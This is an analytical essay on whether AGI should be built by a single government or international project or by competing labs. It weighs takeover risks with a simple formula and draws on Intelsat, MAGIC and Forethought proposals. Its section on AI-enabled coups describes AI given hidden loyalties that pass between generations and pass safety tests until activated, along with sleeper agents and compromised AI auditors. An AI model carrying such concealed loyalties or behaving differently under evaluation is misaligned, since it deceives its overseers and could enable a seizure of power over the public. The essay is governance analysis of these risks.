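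The ability to pause also affects how many gambles a single project takes, since each new generation of AI carries its own risk. A monopoly that trains five generations, with a 5 percent risk each time, faces the same 22.6 percent risk as five companies that train one each. If it stops after two, the risk is about 10 percent. The argument that a single project takes fewer gambles therefore depends on the project pausing, and a monopoly that never pauses gets little benefit from being alone.

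Aschenbrenner's version of a single project might not pause much. He wants its leaders "to build AGI, and to build it fast", so that they gain a lead over China and can then use some of that lead to work on safety. Scher wants a process that makes as few risky attempts as possible. Both propose a single project, but the calculation with *r* at 78 percent describes only Scher's.

A monopoly might also slow AI progress unintentionally. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, called this the most important consideration that Davidson and Hadshar had missed. His example was nuclear fusion, where many groups were making progress in the 1960s until funding concentrated on ever larger tokamaks, one type of reactor, and progress stalled. Another commenter said the delay happened because the necessary magnets and materials didn't exist yet, so the example is hardly conclusive. Hadshar accepted that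 slower progress could leave more time for alignment, but didn't want bureaucracy to be the cause, because it would also make the project less competent.

### Who should be in command

Aschenbrenner also favors a government project because he considers private control more dangerous. He thinks that once AI does most of the work at a lab, its chief executive could plausibly overthrow the US government without help from employees. He argues that courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs failed their first test. He also points out that the armed forces could already seize power, yet nobody proposes giving companies nuclear weapons to prevent it.

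If he is right, a single project under the government would make human takeover less likely, and *d* would be negative. The project would then be worthwhile at any level of AI takeover risk, as long as it didn't increase that risk. But obedient AI could replace the generals, which is the weak point in his argument.

This is also why Aschenbrenner can consistently demand a wartime project while being optimistic about alignment and expecting the standard research methods to work. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds these views hard to reconcile. But someone who thinks the government is a safer owner than a chief executive, and that private labs can't keep their weights from China, doesn't need a high estimate of *a* to want a single project.

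Recent supporters of public control have mostly made this kind of argument. Ackerman calls the seizure of AI companies a question of sovereignty. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, on the website Schneier on Security, proposes turning the two companies into national labs under democratic control if investors abandon them. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in March 2026, while renegotiating a contract with the Pentagon, that he was terrified of AI companies acting as though they had more power than the government (Semafor, *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift*). As in the wider nationalization debate, none of these arguments requires that there be only one project.

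### Is a government project coming anyway?

Aschenbrenner's main claim is a prediction that there will be some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone thinks it is a good idea. He expects scientists and officials to agree, as AI improves, that superintelligence is near. A frightening demonstration, such as AI that helps novices make biological weapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs, will then push the government to act. The labs will merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies. He compares this to March 2020, when the United States went from dismissing Covid to shutting down within weeks. The Manhattan Project also started slowly. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the full-scale effort didn't begin until December 1941.

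By December 2026, the US government had become more involved. During a contract dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had warned Anthropic that he could invoke the Defense Production Act against it. But he was trying to control how one company's technology could be used, and the companies remain separate. Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed, so his prediction could still come true.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that predictions of such a project rest on a mistaken picture of AGI. Governments would fight to keep everyone else from using AGI if it were one all-powerful oracle and army. But if it is more like "intelligence on tap", an input that thousands of businesses combine with their own tools and knowledge, the government can protect its military uses without controlling the whole industry.

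Davidson and Hadshar answer three other arguments that a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but there is room for at least two if revenue is more than twice the cost of training, and antitrust law discourages a monopoly. One company might improve its AI so quickly that it gained a decisive strategic advantage, but the government could prevent this through outside oversight or by making the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best. It could also require the leader to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. Finally, the government could be heavily involved through defense contracts and partnerships without merging the companies. One commenter expected Washington to take control of the companies but keep them separate because a merger would slow them down.

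If Aschenbrenner is right that a single project is inevitable, the alternative to starting one early is starting one later, rather than keeping several projects. That doesn't show that a single project would do more good than harm. He argues that starting earlier would be better because the government would need a couple of years to improve security, prepare officials and build a merged lab that works. Davidson and Hadshar agree that earlier would be better if a merger is coming, but they don't think one is inevitable.

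Whether to push for an early merger depends on how likely a late one is otherwise. Suppose an early merger would lower the expected loss by 2 points compared with a late one, but raise it by 3 points compared with never merging. Pushing for an early merger is then worthwhile only if the chance of a late one without that push is above 60 percent.

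## The case for an international coalition project

If the US government takes over frontier AI development, it could run the project alone or share control with its allies. Supporters of sharing argue that most of a monopoly's safety benefit comes from having no close rivals, and that a coalition would get the same benefit if its members banned frontier training outside the project. A coalition would also be harder to turn into a dictatorship, because an American president who tried would face other governments with a strong interest in preventing it and, in some designs, the means to do so.

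In the earlier worked cases, with *r* at 30 percent, cutting *d* from 10 points to 5 lowers the break-even point from 29 to 16 percent. Someone who puts the risk of AI takeover at 20 percent should then oppose an American project but support a coalition. But a real coalition might not halve *d*, and might also lower *r*, so the case for one depends on how it would work.

### What Intelsat was

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the most detailed design, "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He and Rose Hadshar describe Intelsat's history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In the early 1960s the US government wanted a global satellite network, partly to win the sympathy of developing countries during the Cold War, but it expected that the telephone company AT&T would build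 one that served only rich countries. Although the United States had the technology to act alone, in 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their expected use of the satellite system. This gave the United States 60.1 percent of the vote, and the rules on new members guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so some Europeans had to agree. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to build it. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the network reached every continent by 1969. New agreements in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent.

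Hadshar and MacAskill conclude that several countries can build a strategically important technology together, and that the United States may prefer this even when it could act alone. But some of its reasons for cooperating on satellites don't carry over to AGI. Washington could hardly have won goodwill by imposing a system on everyone else, and control of the satellites didn't let anyone dominate the other members. Everyone also expected the American lead to shrink, so Washington gave up little by promising to renegotiate later. Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to make such a promise if its lead in AI is growing. MacAskill's plan includes a similar promise to settle permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Five years could be far too late if one member had a decisive strategic advantage by then.

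### How Intelsat for AGI would work

The plan has nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share secrets through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the world's chipmakers depend on. Other countries could buy in later.

Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. Under the draft treaty, they would need the project's approval for any training run of more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). They would also have to accept oversight to verify that the resulting model couldn't do much to automate AI research. This ban is the main source of *r*. It would end racing among the members, and the project could slow down, or stop for a few months at a time, once AI began to speed up its own development.

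MacAskill also wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to give it a bigger lead and so more time for caution. This would bring AGI sooner, which he would gladly accept in return for more control over when to stop and start. As with Aschenbrenner's plan, the lead improves safety only if the leaders use it to slow down.

One or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would do the work under contract. This would keep experienced teams in place, so governments would not have to assemble new ones. But if several contractors each built their own AGI, the project would take several of the gambles Scher wants to avoid.

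Non-member countries that didn't train frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its equity, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that kept training them would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill hopes that outsiders would then have less reason to race or steal the weights, which would also raise *r*.

The voting rules are meant to keep *d* low. The United States would have 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages. Votes are proportional to shares, so the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions include which values and limits to build into the AI, when to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights. They would need two thirds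 of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. A U.S. president who wanted the AI to be personally loyal would therefore need five foreign governments to agree, so the support of the other four Five Eyes countries would not be enough.

Requiring the consent of six founders is a much stronger safeguard than requiring two thirds of the votes, because the United States could reach two thirds without any ally. Companies may buy shares but can't vote with them, so if they bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. MacAskill's summary of the plan includes the founders' consent, but the voting clause in his draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote. Any ally negotiating over that text should insist on adding the consent requirement.

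The draft's list of major decisions also omits when to begin a training run. An overall safety policy would need two thirds of the votes, but within that policy the United States could set the pace by itself. Allies would have more say over how the United States uses AGI than over how fast it builds AGI, so the voting rules do more to lower *d* than to raise *r*.

Votes alone wouldn't stop a government that sent soldiers into the data centers. MacAskill would therefore put half the computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. He suspects the US government wouldn't accept this. In a milder version, which he credits to Finnveden, each founding country would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

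The project would also encrypt the model weights so that nobody could read them without the consent of six founders. It could do this with Shamir's secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method. Six points are enough to fix a fifth-degree curve, but a curve through only five of them could cross the vertical axis at any height. The project would use the height of the crossing as the key and give each founder a different point on the curve. Any six founders could work out the key together, while five would learn nothing about it. The protection is weaker while the AI is running, since the chips then have to use the weights.

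### The first project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by Hadshar and MacAskill, argues that it matters a great deal who governs the project. Whoever builds AGI has to decide what to align it to, and the obvious choice is to give the project's board the final say. If AGI then rapidly improves itself into superintelligence, the board would control systems far more capable than anyone else's. It might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. The project could choose to give power back, but until it did, it would be a world government in practice. Its internal voting rules, which its founders might have written in a hurry for a research program, would serve as a world constitution.

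Hadshar and MacAskill think this is likely enough to affect who should be in charge, though they don't predict it, because nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such an explosion of AI progress would be. If a company built AGI first, its chief executive might ignore the board and shareholders and become a dictator. If a single government built it first, the outcome would depend on that country remaining a democracy. If several governments shared control, the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

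MacAskill adds that each country would demand checks on the project because it feared the others, and that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators. If each of the nine founding countries has an independent 10 percent chance of coming under the control of a would-be autocrat, the chance that at least six do is less than 1 in 15,000. This is a best case, because authoritarian movements often spread from one country to another, and an American autocrat might seize the data centers instead of looking for allies. Still, it shows how much a rule requiring broad consent could reduce this risk if everyone obeyed it.

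A coalition would be harder for outsiders to restrain, a drawback that Hadshar and MacAskill partly recognize. They think other countries could potentially restrain a purely American project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A coalition would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. Sharing control makes a dictatorship less likely to emerge inside the project, but leaves fewer people outside who could resist one. I expect the first effect to outweigh the second if the founders really can block decisions, but not otherwise.

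They also want each country's share of the votes fixed in advance, so that no country can gain power after AGI by rapidly multiplying its population, perhaps with digital citizens. They explicitly claim only that all this makes a coalition more desirable, not that a coalition is desirable overall. In her earlier note with Davidson, Hadshar tentatively concluded that centralization is probably net bad because of the risk of concentrated power.

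### Comparison with the alternatives

MacAskill compares a coalition of democracies that includes the United States with three other options.

| Alternative | Why a coalition might be better | Why it might be worse |
|---|---|---|
| US government project | Limits any one country's power; more legitimate; perhaps a larger lead | More bureaucracy; harder to keep secrets |
| Regulated private companies | Less racing; better security | More concentrated power; less innovation |
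| UN-led global project | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian states | Less legitimate; less likely to include China |

He tentatively prefers the coalition to every other option he considers feasible. His main hesitations are that it would be very unusual, might make bad or slow decisions, and would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. He has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal, because he now thinks it more likely that AI progress driven by software alone will be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. The first change weakens the world-government argument and the second lowers *a*, so both make competition look better. Forethought doesn't currently plan to take the work further (*The International AGI Project Series*, 2026).

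In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) ranks private, national and US-led allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, but second to the national project on security and last on feasibility. The national project comes last on resistance to misuse, such as using AI to undermine democracy.

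Belfield and MacAskill both support a coalition but disagree about the sign of *d*. If Belfield is right that an allied project is less open to misuse than private companies are, *d* is negative. It would also be negative for a government project if Aschenbrenner were right about private control. MacAskill counts concentrated power as a drawback of the coalition, which makes *d* positive. MacAskill's position seems more plausible to me. Belfield's argument relies on having several decision-makers, but competing companies also provide that, and each has its own models. Belfield also expects the US government to make the final decisions, while allies could only object or leave.

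Hadshar and MacAskill doubt that the United States would give up as much power as a UN project would require, and worry that a more inclusive project might be more authoritarian. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join a coalition. Hadshar and MacAskill also think most of the benefit of including more people comes from moving beyond a single ruler, though this depends on how bad a human takeover would be.

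### MAGIC, CERN and a network of labs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a more restrictive project in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and would do so in a secure facility in a neutral country such as Singapore. Members would require cloud-computing companies to block any other training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. This limit is a thousandth of MacAskill's and, by Belfield's estimate, a twentieth of the operations used to train GPT-4. Work on narrow AI, for uses such as medical imaging, could continue.

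MAGIC would first try to match existing models with systems it could prove safe, and would stop building if it failed. This is close to the single careful process Scher has in mind, so *r* could be very high. But Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether such a ban is politically feasible, and say much less than MacAskill about how members would control the institution. *d* could be high too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which considers a global project as a way out of a treaty restricting AI development, warns that the project could become powerful compared with any single member state.

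Hausenloy and colleagues, citing the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also mention a looser network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each choosing its own scientific direction. They think a variety of approaches would probably speed up safety research, though it would make security and control harder. No lab would have a monopoly, which should lower *d*. But if nine labs each built an AGI with an independent 5 percent chance of misalignment, the chance that at least one was misaligned would be 37 percent. The labs would therefore need to be able to stop one another from taking a bad gamble, as well as share their findings.

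Bengio has since co-written a different proposal, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). It calls for "bridge powers", mid-sized economies outside the United States and China, to pool their computers, researchers and data. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. However, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The partnership would keep its members from depending on American or Chinese AI, but it would add a frontier developer instead of replacing the existing ones. In the formula, it therefore counts as a version of several projects, with power more widely spread and possibly more racing.

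"CERN for AI" can mean either kind of project. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, uses it for a single civilian effort that pools the resources of many countries and companies. The think tank CFG uses it for a European institute that would spend €35 billion over three years on trustworthy AI research and leave American and Chinese developers free to continue. Someone who supports a CERN for AI therefore may or may not want a monopoly. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI came close. He also said he would probably advocate a pause if every other company agreed to one (*Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the exchange), but neither statement amounts to agreeing to merge.

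### Bureaucracy, theft and defection

A coalition could lose much of its advantage through slow or incompetent decisions. If *a* is 20 percent and *d* is 5 points, a coalition has to remove 24 percent of the risk of AI takeover to be better than competition. One that would otherwise remove 30 percent therefore falls short if it loses more than about a fifth of its safety benefit. To limit this loss, Forethought proposes giving allies influence over a small number of decisions and leaving the rest to Washington. Belfield goes further and would give allies no formal votes, because any voting rule could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. Belfield's closest model is the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share costs under American leadership, but that program is notorious for delays and overspending.

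More countries also mean more people whom a spy could recruit. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen, though several of the other spies there were American. A reader of the *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* report thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to keep the technology from spreading out of a multilateral project, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable. Belfield would put all the computing clusters in the United States under American security, but MacAskill wants half of them abroad so that the US government can't seize them all. Both have good reasons, but a coalition has to accept either more risk of theft, which lowers *r*, or more risk of American defection, which raises *d*.

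Defection is a more serious problem for the main argument for a coalition. Suppose a US seizure of the project would raise the added risk of human takeover back to 10 percentage points. With *a* at 20 percent and *r* at 30 percent, the coalition is worthwhile only if the chance of a seizure is below about one in four. The real limit is probably lower, because a government that breaks a treaty to gain sole control of AGI is more likely than most to abuse it. Hadshar and MacAskill leave open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments once one of them had a decisive strategic advantage.

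### China and political feasibility

Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has important military uses and the risk of espionage would be very high. MacAskill would invite China to join later, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to accept. If China stays out, some of the race between it and the coalition would remain. Belfield thinks a coalition would at least frighten China less than an American project would, since a US president would struggle to secretly win several governments' support for a surprise attack. The coalition could also share edited safety assessments with China.

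Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. A coalition that pooled the West's chips, planned training runs ten times larger and cut AI trade with anyone who kept training could easily have that effect. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, *AI 2040* instead starts with a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway AI progress. That would address the most dangerous rivalry directly, but it requires an agreement with China, which a coalition of allies tries to do without.

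The United States would also have to want a coalition. MacAskill points to shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips as reasons it might. Allies could also threaten to build a rival project or to withhold chipmaking equipment, such as the Dutch lithography machines, which currently have no substitute. Belfield doubts that the threat of a rival project is very credible, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defense.

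*A CERN for AI is a distraction* objects more broadly that the realistic versions would do little for safety, while the versions that would help, such as a pause and a merger of all the companies, are probably unrealistic. Its author would prefer a treaty setting red lines now, then an international body to verify compliance. This is a fair criticism of a research institute that does not change the race. It is a weaker objection to Intelsat for AGI, which concedes a great deal to Washington to be feasible, but that plan still depends on a ban on training outside the project, which no government has yet proposed.

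MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders come to believe that AI could soon improve itself explosively, though he thinks they probably won't. If they do, there may not be much time left to negotiate. Intelsat took two years to get from an act of Congress to a signed agreement, with a small group of countries and far less at stake. He therefore thinks the treaty is worth drafting now, even though he isn't sure that anyone should sign it.

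## The case against: one project removes the checks on its own power

A coalition would restrain a single project by giving several governments a say in it. A purely American project would need checks and balances inside the United States, and Davidson and Hadshar, in their Forethought note, doubt that these would hold. They haven't seen a plan that comes close to explaining what would stop the project from ignoring them once it had huge amounts of power.

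### What competitors do for everyone else

Competing developers restrain each other even if nobody orders them to. A rival lab employs people who understand frontier AI well enough to notice when another developer hides something, and the lab may win customers by exposing it. Customers can demand proof that a model serves them rather than its maker, because they can buy from someone else. If only one project has frontier models, most of the experts work for it, and no competitor gains by uncovering abuse.

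Competition also gives more people access to the technology, since companies have to sell better models sooner and for less money. One commenter on the note said that having many comparably good models had pushed prices close to the cost of running them. A monopoly could charge more, or keep its best models to itself. This would matter much more than losing access to a good chatbot, because Davidson and Hadshar are thinking of AI so capable that people without it would have much less influence over their own lives. A newspaper or an opposition party would have to investigate the government with far weaker AI than the government was using.

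A single project would also be closer to the executive branch than any one of several companies could be. It could draw on the government's money and legal powers, while the government would depend on it for AI. The two would become more like one institution, less able to resist each other.

Congress could try to replace these checks by requiring the project to sell access to its models and disclose what they can do. Davidson and Hadshar think this would help, but less reliably than competition. A government can drop an inconvenient rule, whereas a company that hoards its models while others sell theirs loses its customers.

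Another commenter objected that spreading power widely isn't always good, since nobody wants more countries or companies to have weapons of mass destruction. This is a good reason not to sell AI that can design weapons. But competing companies probably wouldn't sell it to the public either, so the choice is whether one group of insiders has it or several do.

### Davidson and Hadshar's verdict

Davidson and Hadshar think centralization is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. They are more confident that the answer is unclear, and that anyone who is sure centralization would be good is mistaken. They would rather improve whichever arrangement comes about than push for or against a merger, because they think how well the arrangement is designed matters more than the number of projects.

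They list several ways they could be wrong. For example, only a single project might be secure enough against theft, or regulators might fail to restrain competing companies. Their verdict also relies on a fairly low estimate of AI takeover risk, and they admit they haven't modeled the trade-off.

They caution that either arrangement needs a capable government, whether to run a single project or to regulate competing companies, and that the governments able to do one well are likely to be the ones able to do the other. It is therefore misleading to compare a carefully run project with badly regulated companies, as supporters sometimes do, or a corrupt project with well-regulated companies, as critics sometimes do.

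A footnote in the Forethought note describes a case in which a single project would spread power more widely. If competing American companies would otherwise get so far ahead of China that the United States could dominate the world, a slow, bureaucratic project might leave China with enough power to prevent this. Davidson and Hadshar give this possibility little weight because it depends on so many conditions.

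### Three routes to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group could use control of AI to take over a country. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons development.

There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, many of which needed only a few battalions. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson uses the work of political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain why so few troops can be enough. Soldiers don't want to fight on the losing side, so plotters mainly have to convince them that everyone else has already accepted the coup, which is why they seize radio stations. A tenth of an army can win if everyone in the rest believes they are alone in objecting. But the plotters still need that tenth to be willing, and it rarely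 is in established democracies.

AI could remove this obstacle if a leader replaced people with systems that openly obey that leader. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but a robot might obey it. A president could argue that the commander in chief is entitled to obedient machines, and Davidson thinks current US law might allow the military to program them that way. Developers would also face pressure to make AI follow the law, but it is hard to specify what a robot should do when the president and a court disagree about what is legal. In a war, the military might deploy the robots before anyone settled the question.

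AI could also have a hidden loyalty. If AI systems already do most of a project's research, the project's head could order them to build a successor that secretly serves him or her. The successor would pass the loyalty on to the next generation, and eventually to the AI in military equipment. Each generation would behave well in safety tests until ordered to act. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents" that hide their goals this way, though today it would be hard to do this to a major model without colleagues noticing.

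The remaining route is exclusive access to very capable AI. A few executives or officials could use it to plan political campaigns, hack the armed forces or design weapons in secret, while their opponents had nothing comparable. They might get this access for respectable reasons, since a developer that considers a model too dangerous to release may restrict it to a handful of senior people. Once AI does the research, the project also no longer needs most of the employees who would have known about the model.

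Forethought argues that a single project would make hidden loyalties harder to detect, because outsiders would know much less than the project about how to create or find them. The project could audit itself, but the AI doing the audit might have the same hidden loyalty. With several developers of similar ability, one company's AI could watch another's. Exclusive access would also be more likely, because fewer groups would have frontier AI and the project would have no competitor to give it a reason to share. And if the government and the military bought all their AI from one source, a single hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every system they used.

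The report doesn't make the same argument about openly loyal AI. That route depends mostly on what the government decides to buy and what courts and legislators allow. A single project could still make it easier, because there would be no other developer to refuse the order.

Three of the report's five fictional coups begin with a government centralizing AI development. In one, the director of "Project Prometheus" replaces its researchers with obedient AI and has that AI build secret loyalties into every later system. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, military robots surround the White House on the director's orders. The other two stories don't involve a monopoly. In one, a company with a large lead builds a drone army. In the other, officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses, although several are available. Having several developers therefore isn't enough to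 prevent a coup if one is far ahead or everyone chooses the same supplier.

Competition could make hidden loyalties easier to install in one respect, because, as Davidson and Hadshar point out, a chief executive in a fierce race has a good excuse for skipping internal checks. They still expect a single project to be worse overall, and the coup report recommends avoiding centralization unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. That exception could allow a single project if AI takeover is likely enough and the project would reduce that likelihood enough.

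### Losing control slowly

A small group might also end up in control without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described two gradual changes that could lead to this.

First, people would lose the power that comes from being needed. Governments depend on taxpayers, and anyone who wants to run a huge company or invade a country needs the cooperation of thousands of people. If AI can do all valuable work, strikes and refusals lose their force. A government that gets its revenue from the AI industry might care less about its citizens, as often happens in autocracies that depend on oil revenue.

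People might also lose the ability to understand what is happening. Hadshar expects events to move so fast that journalists and judges will need AI to decide what deserves their attention. If that AI is biased, they may miss a permanent transfer of power or mistake it for ordinary corruption. Elections could continue while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy. Party insiders would use biased AI to choose the candidates, and voters would pick whoever offered the most generous benefits.

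Only part of this counts against a single project. Competing companies would automate work too, perhaps faster, so the loss of workers' leverage mostly belongs in *c*, the risk of human takeover that exists anyway. The damage to public knowledge is more relevant to *d*, because a monopoly could bias everybody's information at once. In Hadshar's milder scenarios, a fairly broad set of organizations ends up in charge. That wouldn't be a human takeover as defined earlier, so the harm belongs in *x* with the other effects.

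Hadshar is skeptical of a Manhattan Project for AI and worries about international bodies that would merge all development into one institution. She and MacAskill prefer the version of Intelsat for AGI in which the governing body hires several competing developers.

### What power does to well-meaning leaders

The One Ring essay, which compares a single AGI project to the ring in Tolkien's novels, argues that such a project would be dangerous even if its leaders were decent people who did not set out to seize power. Most people behave well partly because they depend on others who can object or stop cooperating. The leaders of a project powerful enough to ignore everyone would no longer face that pressure. The project would also attract people who wanted to control it, whatever its founders were like.

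The essay draws an analogy with AI alignment. We wouldn't give control of the universe to any AI we know how to build, or to a randomly chosen person. Society works reasonably well because people with roughly similar amounts of power keep influencing one another, not because each could be trusted with all of it.

Another objection is that even a kind ruler dominates people, because they are still at the ruler's mercy, much as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. The essay is deliberately one-sided and accepts that a single project might be the best available option. But if the essay is right, choosing a trustworthy director reduces *d* less than one might hope, because the job could change the director.

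### Secrecy

A government project would probably be more secret than the companies are now. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that developing AGI in secret would increase the risks of losing control of AI and of concentrating power. Outside researchers couldn't find flaws in an alignment plan without seeing it, and legislators couldn't object to uses of AI they didn't know were possible. If the work were classified, an employee who warned the public might go to prison.

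Secrecy therefore lowers *r* and raises *d*. In the example with a break-even point of 16 percent, a single project removes 30 percent of the risk of AI takeover and adds 5 points of human takeover risk. If secrecy reduced the 30 percent to 20 and increased the 5 points to 8, the break-even point would roughly double, to 33 percent.

Companies keep secrets too. They use new models internally for months before releasing them, and once AI speeds up its own development, a delay that long could conceal an enormous advantage. Some secrecy is also needed to stop thieves from copying the methods. But protecting model weights doesn't require hiding what the models can do, and a government that wanted to avoid embarrassment could easily use security as an excuse to hide their capabilities.

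### Would companies concentrate power anyway?

Supporters can reply that competition won't last. Forethought noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a prominent test of scientific knowledge. If rising training costs or automated AI research left one of them far ahead, its chief executive would have most of the advantages of the head of a national monopoly.

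If that is likely, the extra danger of a single project is smaller. Suppose the risk of human takeover is 30 percent with a single project and 10 percent with competition. Then *d* is 20 points, and with *r* at 30 percent and the two catastrophes equally bad, the break-even point is 49 percent. If the risk with competition is 25 percent instead, *d* is only 5 points and the break-even point falls to 19 percent. A higher *c* makes a single project slightly less attractive if *d* stays the same, as the earlier cases showed, but much more attractive if *d* shrinks because the companies would end up nearly as powerful as the project.

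Critics of a merger can answer that risking a monopoly is still better than guaranteeing one. Regulators would have time to stop a leading company from pulling away, and if they failed, a government separate from the company could still oppose it.

Aschenbrenner gives the other reply, that a chief executive is less accountable than a president. The coup report partly supports this, since it describes the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to install hidden loyalties, because they have so much authority over their organizations and could demand unrestricted access to the models.

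But a government project would also have a director who could do what a chief executive could do, and the president would be close enough to use the AI too. The president's access is worrying because an elected leader can carry out an executive coup, gradually removing the checks on their own power. Davidson explains in the AXRP interview that mature democracies have resisted these coups less well than military ones. Venezuela went from a fairly healthy democracy to an authoritarian state this way. Aschenbrenner's comparison would favor a government project over one private monopoly, but it is much less persuasive when the alternative is several companies that a separate government can regulate.

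### What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Companies can check the government only if at least one is willing to refuse it, as Anthropic did in 2026. It refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, two of the tools a would-be dictator would most want. Anthropic was otherwise willing to work with the military. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026) that it was the first frontier company to put models on the government's classified networks. He estimated that the company already supported 98 or 99 percent of potential uses, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no*.

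Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events in the court's opinion. In January, Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Amodei three days to accept. Amodei refused on February 26 and said publicly, according to the broadcaster DW, that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. In March, Hegseth declared Anthropic's model, Claude, a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered it removed within 180 days.

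On September 25, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its information systems posed a national-security risk.

The appeals ruling may not be final. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

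The dispute partly supports Davidson and Hadshar. Because Anthropic was independent, the public learned what the Pentagon was demanding, and courts had to consider whether the government could punish the company. An engineer with the same objections inside a government project could have resigned, but the project would have kept the model.

However, Anthropic could only withhold its own AI. The Pentagon was free to buy from companies that accepted its terms, so competition makes refusal possible but also less effective. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 30 percent chance of refusing a dangerous demand. The chance that at least one refuses, and perhaps alerts the public, is 83 percent, but the chance that all five refuse and the government gets nothing is only 0.2 percent. If punishment lowers each company's chance of refusing to 10 percent, the chance of any refusal drops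 to 41 percent. Several developers are therefore much better at alerting the public than at blocking a demand, and a government that punishes refusals can make even a warning less likely without merging the companies.

### Why the best number may be two or three

Davidson ranks two projects above both one and six, which makes sense if a second developer provides most of the protection against a human takeover. A second developer can audit the first, give the government another supplier and hire the first's dissatisfied employees, while a sixth adds much less protection.

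The table shows how this could work if each project still has Scher's 5 percent chance of misalignment, independent of the others, and one misaligned project is enough to cause an AI takeover. The human takeover risks are invented, and apply only if no AI takeover happens.

| Number of projects | AI takeover risk | Human takeover risk | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 12% | 21% |
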